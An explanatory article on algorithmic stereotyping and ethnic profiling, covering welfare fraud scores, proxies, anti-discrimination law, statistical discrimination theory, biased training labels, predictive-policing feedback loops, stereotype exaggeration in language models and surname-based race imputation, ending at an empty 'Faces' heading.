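# Algorithmic Stereotyping and Ethnic Profiling by AI Systems

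## What algorithmic stereotyping and ethnic profiling mean

Algorithmic stereotyping happens when a computer system assigns a person traits, such as dishonesty or low skill, because of the group they belong to or seem to belong to. When the group is ethnic and the person is suspected or checked as a result, this is a form of ethnic profiling. Welfare agencies, police forces, employers and the makers of chatbots and image software run systems that can do this.

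In an invented example, Hodan was born in a European city to parents from Somalia, and she claims housing benefit. A computer at the benefits office scores every claim from 0 to 1, and the office checks all claims that score above 0.7. Hodan's scores 0.81, so a caseworker stops her payment and asks for three months of bank statements. Nothing on her form contradicts the office's other information about her. But her file includes her first name, her postcode, the number of people at her address, and a note that she once asked for a letter in Somali for her mother.

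### The two steps of imputation

Imputation means assigning a person a characteristic that nobody has observed. A prejudiced clerk with Hodan's file would do this twice. The clerk would first infer her group from cues (the name, postcode and language note suggest a Somali family), then infer a trait from the group (the clerk believes such families misreport their income). Either inference can be wrong on its own. The clerk may put a neighbour with no foreign relatives in the wrong group because the neighbour has the same postcode and also lives in a crowded flat. The clerk identifies Hodan's group correctly but still has no evidence about her honesty.

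The second inference rests on a stereotype, a generalised belief about a group's traits that people apply to its members regardless of what each member is like. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) defines the word similarly, as an overgeneralisation about an individual's characteristics based on their demographic group.

A computer can reach the clerk's result without either of the clerk's beliefs. The number on Hodan's claim is a risk score, an estimate of how likely a person is to break a rule. An office uses it to choose whom to check. Programmers often build such a score from old files. Each file carries a label, the recorded outcome that the system learns to predict, which here is "error found" or "no error found". Suppose inspectors recorded an error in 8 of every 100 old claims with both Hodan's postcode and a foreign-language note, and in 3 of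 every 100 other claims. A system fitted to these files will give new claims with that postcode and note a higher score, because that best reproduces the labels. The files have no column for ethnicity and the program never looks up a rate for Somalis, but the weights it gives to the postcode and the note replace both of the clerk's steps.

The gap between 8 and 3 is also weaker evidence about Somali families than it looks. A file is labelled "error found" only if somebody examined it, so an office that examined one district more intensively will have found more errors there. An honest mistake on a form in a second language may also get the same label as fraud.

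The postcode and the language note are proxies, which are recorded features that carry information about ethnicity. The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling* gives the standard example of postal codes linked to segregated parts of a city. Amnesty International, which campaigns for states to stop using risk scores in policing, migration and social security, points out in *Automating Suspicion* (2026) that a profile as a whole can single out one group even when each variable correlates only weakly with ethnicity. Deleting the postcode would therefore help Hodan only to the extent that the rest of her file doesn't carry the same information.

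Language models can work from text such as a CV or a conversation, without columns of data. A language model is a system trained to predict text, which then writes, rates or decides in response to instructions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes the same two steps in these models: the model deduces a user's background from nuances in the prompt, then changes its answer to match. Researchers call this implicit personalisation. Neplenbroek and colleagues looked for the first step in three small open models, which are now rather dated. Their simulated users never stated a race but mentioned things that people associate with one, such as a fondness for miso soup. A simple classifier, trained on the models' internal activity, then estimated which group that activity indicated. All three models inferred users' groups from such cues, particularly for race and gender, and for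 some groups the inference persisted after the user had plainly said otherwise. So a model can contain something very like an ethnicity variable that no programmer put there. Some of this is welcome, since a user may want recommendations that suit their culture. It becomes a problem when the inferred group affects the quality of the answer, or what the model assumes about the user's abilities and character.

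### Profiling and individual grounds

Ethnic profiling means singling people out for suspicion or checks because of their ethnicity, their national origin or a stand-in for these, without individual grounds. If Hodan's employer had reported a higher wage than she did, the office would have had individual grounds for a check, and Amnesty International does not count checking such a discrepancy as profiling. The same goes for a police search based on a description of a particular suspect. But Hodan's score is based on how the claims of people who resemble her turned out.

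International bodies have mostly defined the practice for the police, usually as "racial profiling", and their definitions differ. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination counts every case in which officers rely "to any degree" on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin when deciding whom to investigate or whether someone is engaged in crime. Under the *General Policy Recommendation N° 11 on Combating Racism and Racial Discrimination* (2007) of the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission (ECRI), the police are profiling only when they use such grounds "with no objective and reasonable justification". An agency may therefore argue that it had good reasons, although ECRI adds that it can hardly have them unless officers are following a specific suspect description.

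ECRI also makes clear that officers who question a man because they wrongly take him for a Muslim have still profiled him on grounds of religion. This matters a good deal for automated inference, because wrongly attributing a trait to someone is no defence.

A benefits office with no police powers falls outside both definitions, though the reasoning behind its score may be identical. Amnesty International extends the idea to welfare and migration authorities, which seems sensible, since the check feels much the same to Hodan whichever agency orders it. Amnesty International (2021) prefers the term "ethnic profiling" because the discriminatory practice goes beyond race.

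### Race, ethnicity, nationality, caste and religion

It is often hard to say which group a system has singled out. Hodan is Black, Muslim, a Somali speaker, a citizen of the country she was born in and a child of immigrants, and a score that disadvantages her could reflect any of these. Caste, the hereditary ranking of families in South Asian societies, can divide people who share a nationality, a language and a religion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release on a dispute about Danish public housing, explains that ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors, including nationality, religion, language, culture and background. Nationality or country of birth alone is not enough. The Court added, however, that a criterion may be tied to ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups.

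The EU's main law on racial and ethnic discrimination, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, so an agency whose score uses citizenship can reply that it considered nationality, not ethnic origin. This was an issue in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty International accepts that an agency can properly ask about citizenship where the law makes it a condition for a visa or a benefit. But it argues that when an agency uses citizenship to calculate risk, citizenship serves only to mark out people of a certain origin, and the distinction is in fact one of race. The argument is persuasive as a description of what such a score does. Its success in an EU court is less certain, because a claimant would have to connect the citizenship criterion to ethnic origin by something more than citizenship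 itself.

Official categories add a further complication, since every country draws them for its own purposes:

- The United States began in 1977 with four races and a separate distinction between Hispanic and non-Hispanic origin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the government split Asians from Pacific Islanders in 1997, and in 2024 it merged race and ethnicity into one question and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. Agencies have until March 2029 to comply. The Office of Management and Budget's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) calls the resulting seven categories socio-political constructs and disclaims any biological meaning.
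- Swedish statisticians use "foreign background", which covers people born abroad or with both parents born abroad.
- Danish housing law refers to "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", and counts Australia and the whole of the EU as Western.
- France strictly limits ethnic statistics. INSEE's *Ethnic-based statistics*, a page by the national statistics office, traces the limits to data protection law and a 2007 decision of the Constitutional Council.
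- India will ask people their caste in its 2027 census, a first since independence, according to Down To Earth's *Census 2027 to include question related to caste* (2026).

These choices limit what anyone can later prove about a system. An American auditor may be able to compare Black and white applicants. A Swedish auditor can compare people with and without a foreign background, which puts someone like Hodan in the same group as an engineer from Norway. A French auditor may have no ethnic data to compare. Who assigns the category also varies. Self-identification has been the preferred method under American standards since 1997, whereas a program that guesses ethnicity from a surname assigns the category without the person's input.

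### Harm through decisions and harm through depiction

Hodan suffered harm through a decision when the office stopped her money and made her prove her innocence. A refused job, a police check and a fine are also harms of this kind. Harm through depiction comes from a demeaning label or image, as when photo software attaches an insulting tag to a Black person's portrait, or an image generator draws a thief with dark skin whenever a user asks for a thief. In the image generator example, no particular person has lost a job or a payment, but the picture is insulting to everyone who resembles it.

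The law applies more easily to decisions than to depictions. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination holds that stereotyping violates human rights law when someone puts stereotypical assumptions into practice so as to undermine people's enjoyment of their rights, which suggests that a stereotype alone is not a violation. EU law still offers some basis for challenging depictions. The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted that offensive and stigmatising classifications in a law, or in its preparatory documents, may themselves establish less favourable treatment. The Council of the European Union's directive also treats harassment as discrimination, including unwanted conduct related to ethnic origin that has the effect of violating a person's dignity and creating a degrading environment. Neither the ruling nor the directive concerns image software, and it is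 unclear how far a court would extend them.

The two harms can also reinforce each other. The UN committee warns that police profiling portrays the targeted groups as more prone to crime, and this portrayal then influences public debate.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under the Council of the European Union's directive, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. The office would discriminate directly if it raised every Somali claimant's score by 0.1. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people of some ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has an objective justification. For example, a rule that flags every household of more than five people doesn't refer to origin, but it may mostly affect families like Hodan's.

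To justify the rule, the office would have to meet several conditions. It needs a legitimate aim, such as recovering money paid in error. The rule must suit that aim, so it fails if checks on large households find no more errors than checks on households picked at random. It must also be necessary, so it fails if a less harmful method, such as comparing declared wages with employers' records, would achieve the aim. Finally, in Amnesty International's version of the test, drawn from the European Court of Human Rights, the gain must outweigh the disadvantage to the people affected and their community. Courts have refused to accept administrative inconvenience or stereotypes as sufficient reasons.

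An EU agency can almost never use this kind of argument to defend direct discrimination on ethnic grounds. The directive makes narrow exceptions, chiefly for genuine occupational requirements and for measures that compensate for disadvantage. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, was similarly strict in *Timishev v. Russia* (2005). In a judgment that ECRI quotes, it held that a democratic society cannot objectively justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin.

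It therefore matters a great deal whether using a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination. Amnesty International gives using proxies for race in a risk score as an example of direct discrimination. The Court of Justice of the European Union is more cautious. It leaves the national court to determine whether a criterion is truly based on ethnic origin, and allows that court to consult the documents in which officials prepared the law. With a learned score there may be no such documents, because no official chose the weight on Hodan's postcode, so the indirect route looks more promising for most claimants. Under the directive, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof passes to the other side, except in criminal cases. National rules may also let claimants rely on statistics.

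### What code, records and experiments can show

Hodan's lawyer could look for those facts in the program itself. Code and documentation show which inputs a system uses, for instance whether citizenship is one of them and how much it adds to the score. That may quickly settle a charge of direct discrimination. It does not show who receives high scores, since inputs that look harmless can still produce very unequal results.

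She would need the office's case records, sorted by group, for that, because they show whom the system affects. ECRI asks the police to record the outcomes of checks as well as their number, so that researchers can see whether the ratio of checks to convictions differs between minorities and everyone else. Statisticians disagree over which gaps between groups count as unfair, and they cannot tell what caused a gap from the gap alone. If Somali families in the city tend to be large, she may not be able to tell from the records alone whether household size or the language note raised their scores.

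A researcher can separate the two by submitting the same case twice and changing only one cue. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 50 scenarios, each a five-turn conversation, in matched versions that differ only in whether the user hints at their race, gender or age. In the versions with hints, the user gives one per turn, such as a food or a hobby, in random order, and never names the group. If the answers differ systematically between versions, the hints are the cause. The finding holds for the system and cue tested and may not carry over to others. For example, a test showing that a chatbot treats two first names alike is not evidence about a fraud score that uses postcodes.

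## The theory of how prediction assigns traits to groups

A trained predictor like the one that scored Hodan's claim estimates the average outcome for people with similar records. Suppose that 100 old claims match Hodan's in every feature the office records, and that inspectors found an error in 8 of them. The program has the same information about each of these claims, so it must give them all the same estimate. If programmers label an error 1 and a clean file 0, and judge an estimate by its squared difference from the label, the best estimate is the average, 0.08. An estimate of 0 for every claim gives a total squared difference of 8, while 0.08 gives 7.36, the lowest possible total. In practice few old files match a new one exactly, so the program also uses files that match in part.

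The estimate is right about the 100 claims as a group, but it doesn't describe any one claimant, since 92 made no error and 8 did. More features would narrow the comparison, say to claimants of Hodan's age with her rent and household size, but the estimate would still be an average over other people.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists studied this kind of reasoning in employers long before benefits offices automated it. They call it statistical discrimination when someone uses a person's group as a stand-in for a quality they can't observe, such as skill or honesty. The theory goes back to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, who proposed different explanations of how inequality can arise without prejudice against the group. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys both explanations and the work that followed.

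In the model that grew out of Phelps's *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (1972), an employer wants to know an applicant's skill but sees only the applicant's group and a test score, which contains some error. If skill and test error both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimated skill = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of test error)

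When the test is precise, w is close to 1 and the group hardly matters, but as the test gets noisier, w falls toward 0 and the employer in effect comes to treat everyone as average for their group.

Suppose two applicants both score 80 on a test, one from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. An employer who gives equal weight to the applicant's score and the group's average estimates their skill at 70 and 65. The second applicant's estimate is five points lower because of how other people performed.

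This can happen even when the groups are equally skilled. Suppose that both average 60 but the test is less reliable for the minority, perhaps because employers and minority applicants don't share a first language. If w is one half for the majority and one quarter for the minority, majority and minority applicants who score 80 again get estimates of 70 and 65, but those who score 40 get 50 and 55. Average pay is the same for both groups, but the minority misses out on the best jobs. Fang and Moro describe a version by Cornell and Welch in which the dominant group can send employers more signals of ability. As the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that the dominant group fills every job approaches one.

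A high fraud score counts against a claimant because it can trigger a check. If an office simply had less information about minority claimants, their scores would cluster closer to the average, and fewer of them would reach a high threshold for a check. So when a risk score flags a minority more often, limited information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the group averages in the data are worth examining.

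Arrow asked where the averages come from. In his model, a firm has to pay to find out whether a worker has the skill for a better job, and workers decide whether to train based on the wages they expect. In an invented example, a skilled worker is worth 100 to the firm, a test costs 10, a worker who fails it earns nothing, and unskilled jobs pay 30. If employers believe that half of one group is skilled, they expect to run two tests for each skilled worker they find and break even at a wage of 80. If they believe that only a fifth of another group is skilled, they expect to run five tests and can offer only 50. Training therefore raises pay by 50 in the first group but only 20 in the second.

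Now suppose that training costs are the same in both groups, with half the members of each able to train for less than 50 and a fifth for less than 20. Half of one group trains and a fifth of the other does, so both beliefs come true, although the groups started out identical. Economists call these beliefs self-fulfilling stereotypes. A program trained on data from this labour market would estimate both groups' skill correctly, and its users could easily mistake the skill gap for a reason to hold the employers' beliefs, when those beliefs caused it.

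### Proxies and uneven checking

An invented example shows how strongly a postcode such as Hodan's can act as a proxy for ethnicity. An office has 1,000 claimants, of whom 200 belong to a minority. District D is home to 60% of the minority claimants and 10% of the others. A rule that flags all residents of D flags 120 minority claimants and 80 others. Minority claimants are therefore six times as likely to be flagged, even though the rule does not use ethnicity.

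Suppose also that 5% of claimants make errors, regardless of group or district. Checking the 200 files in district D finds 10 errors, the same number that checking 200 files at random would be expected to find. The office also investigates 114 of the 190 minority claimants who made no errors, and 76 of the 760 other claimants who made none.

A program may learn such a useless rule from an office's records, even though no office would adopt it on purpose. Suppose that inspectors used to check 30% of minority files and 10% of the others, choosing at random within each group. They found 3 errors in 60 minority files and 4 in 80 other files, a rate of 5% in both groups. If the database counts every unchecked file as clean, it shows an error rate of 1.5% for the minority and 0.5% for everyone else. The whole difference arises because the inspectors checked minority files at three times the rate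 of the others.

The uneven checks also distort the figures for districts:

| | Claimants | True errors | Files checked | Errors found | Recorded error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 200 | 10 | 60 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 40 | 80 | 4 | 0.5% |
| District D | 200 | 10 | 44 | 2.2 (expected) | 1.1% |
| Other districts | 800 | 40 | 96 | 4.8 (expected) | 0.6% |

A program that never sees ethnicity would learn from these records that D is nearly twice as risky as the rest of the city, and would rank D's residents first for next year's checks.

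Programmers who notice the problem can train only on checked files. In this example, both groups would then show the true rate of 5%, provided the inspectors chose files at random. If they had checked minority claimants on a hunch and majority claimants only on strong evidence, the checked files would overstate the majority's rate. Without knowing how an office picked its past cases, nobody can tell which way its labels are wrong.

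### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can mislead even when the records are complete. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Its developers left race out of the inputs and trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that expensive patients are the ones who need help. The researchers obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to compare the program's predictions with how ill the patients were.

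The algorithm's scores corresponded to similar costs for Black and White patients, but to different levels of need. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

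Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a program that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. All of these patients had insurance, but poorer ones may still lack the transport or time off work to get care. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust of the health system and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

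To measure the effect on patients, the team simulated a selection without the bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The hospital's doctors had some discretion over enrolment but corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the doctors had followed the scores alone.

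The researchers then trained three programs of their own on the same data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. Their share was 21.0% when the label was avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. All three labels are defensible and their scores are highly correlated, yet the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

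*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses the same case to test AEquity, a method for detecting a biased label early by comparing candidate labels on a small sample. The sample here was 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of each race. The paper reports that this was enough to identify the label with the least bias.

That is encouraging for hospitals, which have other measures of illness to choose from. A benefits office, however, has no objective test for dishonesty, and its alternatives to the "error found" label mostly come from the same inspectors.

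### Feedback loops

A program's scores can also shape the data that programmers later use to retrain it. If the office sends its inspectors to district D, most of next year's recorded errors will come from D, and retraining on those records will reinforce D's high score. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to choose areas for patrol.

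In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the predictive policing software PredPol on crime records from Oakland, California. They chose PredPol because its makers had published its method, which is adapted from earthquake forecasting. Each recorded crime raises the predicted crime rate in its area for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, so its founders presented it as race-neutral.

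Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland without police data by applying rates from a national health survey to a simulated population with the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city. But police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas of largely non-white, low-income residents as elsewhere. Using these records, PredPol would have directed patrols at Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

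Up to this point, the software only reproduces an existing bias. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever PredPol sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The forecasts then concentrated increasingly on the areas PredPol had already targeted.

Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of drug users' homes is a poor map of drug crime. Lum replies in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors, that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that the simulated loop would appear wherever drug crime actually occurred. The last point seems right, but the twofold racial gap is informative only if the survey estimates are roughly correct for Oakland.

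Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes PredPol's response that it does not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce the law selectively. So the Oakland result describes what the method would do with such data, and PredPol's customers may never have used it that way. But by giving this reason, PredPol also accepts the central point that records which depend on officers' choices are unsafe to learn from. The founders later ran a study in Los Angeles and, according to The Markup (2021), found about the same overall rate of arrests for people of colour whether the software or human analysts picked the hot spots. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, who may well have been working from equally slanted records.

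*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show how little it takes to start the loop. One officer covers two areas, and an urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer sees a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The model makes the favourable assumption that the officer finds crime at exactly its true rate.

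If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a random split rather than an even one, and the odds of each split depend only on the balls present at the start. The result is more extreme if the rates differ. With a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually patrols only B, although a fair allocation would give A nearly 48% of the patrols.

Residents also report crimes, and their reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let s be the weight of residents' reports in the data and x the long-run share of patrols that go to A. That share has to equal A's share of newly recorded crime, so with the same two crime rates:

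x = [0.10s + 0.10(1 − s)x] ÷ [0.21s + (1 − s)(0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))]

If reports carry half the weight, A gets 46.4% of patrols, close to its fair share. If they carry a tenth, A gets 37.6%, and if they carry a hundredth, only 9.0%. Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reports weaken the loop without removing it, but the size of the effect matters for policy. Burglary should be much less prone to runaway patrols than drug possession, because victims usually report burglaries and drug possession is rarely reported. Benefit errors probably resemble drug possession, since an office discovers most of them by checking for them. The calculation also assumes that residents of both areas are equally willing to call the police, which Lum and Isaac give reasons to doubt.

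### How a small difference becomes a stereotype

Bad labels and feedback loops can make groups appear to differ when they do not. People also exaggerate differences that do exist. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) explains this exaggeration with an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. When people think about a group, they first think of the types of people who are more common in that group than in others, even if those types are rare in all of them.

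Florida's reputation as a state of old people is an example. Bordalo and colleagues report that 17.4% of its residents are 65 or over, compared with 13.1% nationally. People aged 20 to 44 are the state's largest age group, at 31.7%, but they are slightly less common there than in the country as a whole, so people don't generally associate that age group with Florida.

One version of the model multiplies the true share of each type by a power of its likelihood ratio, which is the share in the group divided by the share in a comparison group:

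stereotyped share ∝ true share × (share in group ÷ share in comparison group)^θ

The results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The number θ measures how strongly people overweight what is distinctive, and when it is 0 they see the group accurately. Suppose that 6% of a minority and 4% of everyone else make errors on their claims. A caseworker with a θ of 1 will believe that 8.9% of the minority and 2.6% of the others make errors, and so will see a gap of more than 6 percentage points instead of 2.

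Beliefs about a group also depend on which group it is compared with. In a laboratory test, Bordalo and colleagues showed people a group of everyday objects next to a second group, and changing the second group changed what people believed about the first. Under the model, beliefs are most distorted when the distinctive type is both rare and extreme. They give ethnic stereotypes about crime and terrorism as examples, because the great majority of people in every group are honest and peaceful.

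The evidence that people exaggerate group differences is weaker for ethnicity than for age and politics. According to the same paper, many studies have found that beliefs about race are roughly accurate, while others have found that people overstate or understate the real differences.

A predictor fitted to averages has no θ and would estimate the two error rates at 6% and 4%. But an office can produce a similar exaggeration when it turns estimates into decisions. Suppose it can make 200 checks, 200 of its 1,000 claimants belong to the minority, and its data show no other differences between claimants. Ranking by risk puts every minority claimant above everyone else, so a gap of 2 percentage points leads the office to check the entire minority and nobody else. These checks find 12 errors, compared with about 9 if the office had chosen claimants at random.

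Language models may also exaggerate in the way people do, since they learn associations from what people write. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, tested this on American political parties. They asked models where each party stands on scales such as public against private health insurance, and compared the answers with the positions that the parties' own supporters gave in surveys. The equation they used, which comes from Bordalo and colleagues, is:

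predicted average = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × other group's true average

If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a γ of 0.25 moves the estimate for Republicans to 5.5. The models often exaggerated the parties' positions, and by more than human respondents did when asked the same question. Adding a warning about this error to the prompt only partly reduced it. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old, and people may write about parties in more polarised terms than about ethnic groups. The study therefore gives a reason to test whether models also exaggerate the traits of ethnic groups, but it does not show how large any such exaggeration would be.

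### Whether an accurate average justifies suspicion

An office has one remaining defence for checking the minority first. If it measures its error rates with random checks and finds that they really are 6% for the minority and 4% for everyone else, it could argue that it is making good use of evidence.

The argument has some force. Every judgement about a person relies on generalisation, even one that seems individual. An employer's report that Hodan earned more than she declared only counts against her because such reports are usually right. A check also doesn't establish that anyone did wrong, and if the office has to check somebody, it may as well look where it expects to find more. Economists have a version of this defence. Fang and Moro note that in Phelps's model, employers pay all workers according to their expected productivity, given what the employer knows. One common definition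 of "economic discrimination" is paying two workers differently when their expected productivity is the same, so pay in this model doesn't qualify.

The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) lists statistical profiling as a type of discrimination, alongside the intentional and subtle kinds. The economist William Spriggs rejects the concept of "statistical discrimination" itself. Quartz reports his view that it is an example of racism within economic theory, because it presents bigoted beliefs as conclusions from observed group differences. His criticism is a fair warning about how people use the concept, and it arguably finds support in Arrow's model, in which employers can themselves produce the differences they observe.

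In its 2026 report, Amnesty International disputes that the averages are accurate. It objects that governments train risk scores on administrative data they collected for other purposes. It also argues that nobody can reliably measure an individual's risk of committing fraud, and that even flawless data would not make a score neutral, because officials still decide what to predict. Citing a growing number of AI researchers, it calls the practice pseudoscience.

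This claim seems too strong if it covers all prediction, because random checks can measure a group's error rate, and the health programme improved a great deal once it had a better label. But it reasonably describes a score whose owners have never run random checks, and Amnesty International found remarkably little published evidence that government risk scores work. The defence therefore fails in many real cases even without ethical objections.

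Where the averages are accurate, the main reply is that they still give the office no individual grounds for suspecting Hodan. If she had declared her wage correctly, her employer's report would have matched her form, so honest claimants can generally avoid that kind of suspicion. But nothing she writes on the form will change the error rate in her postcode. Because honesty doesn't protect people from a check based on group rates, the check also gives them no extra reason to be honest.

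A defender of using group evidence can answer that if it is always unfair, so are some practices that few people consider unfair. Food inspectors visit restaurants more often than bookshops, and insurers charge young drivers more, without evidence against the particular restaurant or driver.

The better version of the reply is that ethnicity can affect people for longer, and in more parts of life, than youth does. Young drivers grow older, and their age raises the price of one product. Hodan's name and background stay with her for life, and may count against her at the tax office, at the border and in a job application. Each agency's own check is a small burden, but the total falls on the same families year after year. In the example with 200 checks, the office finds about 3 more errors than random checks would, but everyone it investigates belongs to the minority, including all 188 of its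 honest members.

Another reply is that the office may have helped to cause the difference. If the minority makes more mistakes because the office prints its forms in one language, checking those claimants first harms them a second time. Amnesty International similarly argues that risk scores compound past injustices. Defenders can reply that ignoring accurate information also harms people, for instance by letting debts from honest mistakes grow until repayment is ruinous.

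The importance of past injustice here depends on what the score is used for. Black patients in the health study were sicker than White patients, probably in part because of unequal treatment, and predicting their illness accurately would have brought them more care. An accurate fraud score, however, brings the disadvantaged group more investigations. An office that finds a real gap in error rates could use it to direct help, as the hospital should have, by providing an interpreter before sending an inspector.

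## Systems built to infer a person's ethnicity

Some systems are designed to infer a person's ethnicity, unlike the score on Hodan's claim, which never identifies her as Somali. These systems take a name, a face or a voice and return an ethnic group or a region of origin. Certain welfare and visa scores require no such inference because the file already states the person's nationality. Software can also infer ethnicity from material that seems to contain no trace of it, such as an X-ray or a résumé without a name.

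### Surnames and neighbourhoods

American banks, regulators and researchers often want to compare racial groups but lack data on individuals' race. Mortgage applicants may leave the question blank, and according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), most states, including California, don't collect the information when people register to vote. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address.

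BISG begins with census tables of how people with each surname described their race. It then adjusts those shares for the person's neighbourhood, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in:

probability of a group ∝ group's share of the surname × (group's share of the neighbourhood ÷ group's share of the country)

The last step is to rescale the results to add up to 100%. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) uses a different second factor, the share of the group's members who live in the neighbourhood, but the answer is the same.

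Denise Carter is an invented Black woman, and the figures for her surname and neighbourhood are also invented. For simplicity, the example uses only three groups.

| | Share of surname | Neighbourhood ÷ country | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75 | 0.4125 | 21% |
| Black | 38% | 48% ÷ 12% = 4 | 1.5200 | 78% |
| Other | 7% | 7% ÷ 28% = 0.25 | 0.0175 | 1% |

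Denise's surname alone suggests that she is more likely to be White. Adding her address to the calculation gives a 78% probability that she is Black. If she buys a house in a suburb that is 90% White, 3% Black and 7% other, the same calculation gives an 88% probability that she is White.

The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true. The census counts both Vietnamese and Korean families as Asian, for instance, but they have different surnames and may live in different areas. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) tries to correct for this by adding voter records, which show which surnames occur where. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census also often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many minority surnames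 because too few people have them.

Denise's move to the suburb illustrates the best-known weakness of BISG. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, tested it on voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina who had stated their race, and found that it labelled 28.0% of non-White voters as White. The three work for a company that developed a competing method, which made this mistake for 17.8%. They retracted an earlier figure of 41.8% for BISG because it came from a different experiment. They cite work by Argyle and Barber, which also found that BISG often labelled minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Argyle and Barber put its overall error rate among Florida voters at 15.1%, but in a mostly White electorate a method can have a low overall error rate and still mislabel many of the non-White voters.

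Marriage causes another kind of error. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) used records of more than 38 million voters in six states to test a version of BISG that also uses first names. This version correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Many women take their husband's surname, and if he belongs to another group, the method tends to assign them to his.

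North Carolina's records allowed a direct check because they include the surnames women had before changing them. Among Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, the method was right for 10.9% using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. Such marriages explain only part of the difference between the sexes. When Dasanaike left these women out, the gap among Asian voters in the six states fell from 9.6 percentage points to 4.9.

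Auditors use BISG to look for discrimination, but its errors can make disparities look smaller than they are. Suppose a bank approves 80% of its 800 White applicants and 60% of its 200 Black applicants. An auditor's software labels 30% of the Black applicants White and 5% of the White applicants Black. If these errors are unrelated to approval, the auditor will find approval rates of 78.5% and 64.4%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20. Chalavadi and colleagues cite research on small-business lending in which such errors reduced the measured gap by as much as 43%.

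The errors can also exaggerate a gap. In the same example, suppose the Black applicants labelled White are mostly prosperous people like Denise, and the bank approves 80% of them. The remaining Black applicants must then have a much lower approval rate, and the auditor will find a gap of 22 points. The measured gap is therefore only an estimate, and the true gap may be large even when the measured one is small.

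Like the prejudiced clerk, the auditor infers applicants' groups, but only to measure how the bank treated them, without assuming anything about the applicants' honesty. A bank could, however, use the probabilities from the same formula to decide whom to refuse.

### Faces

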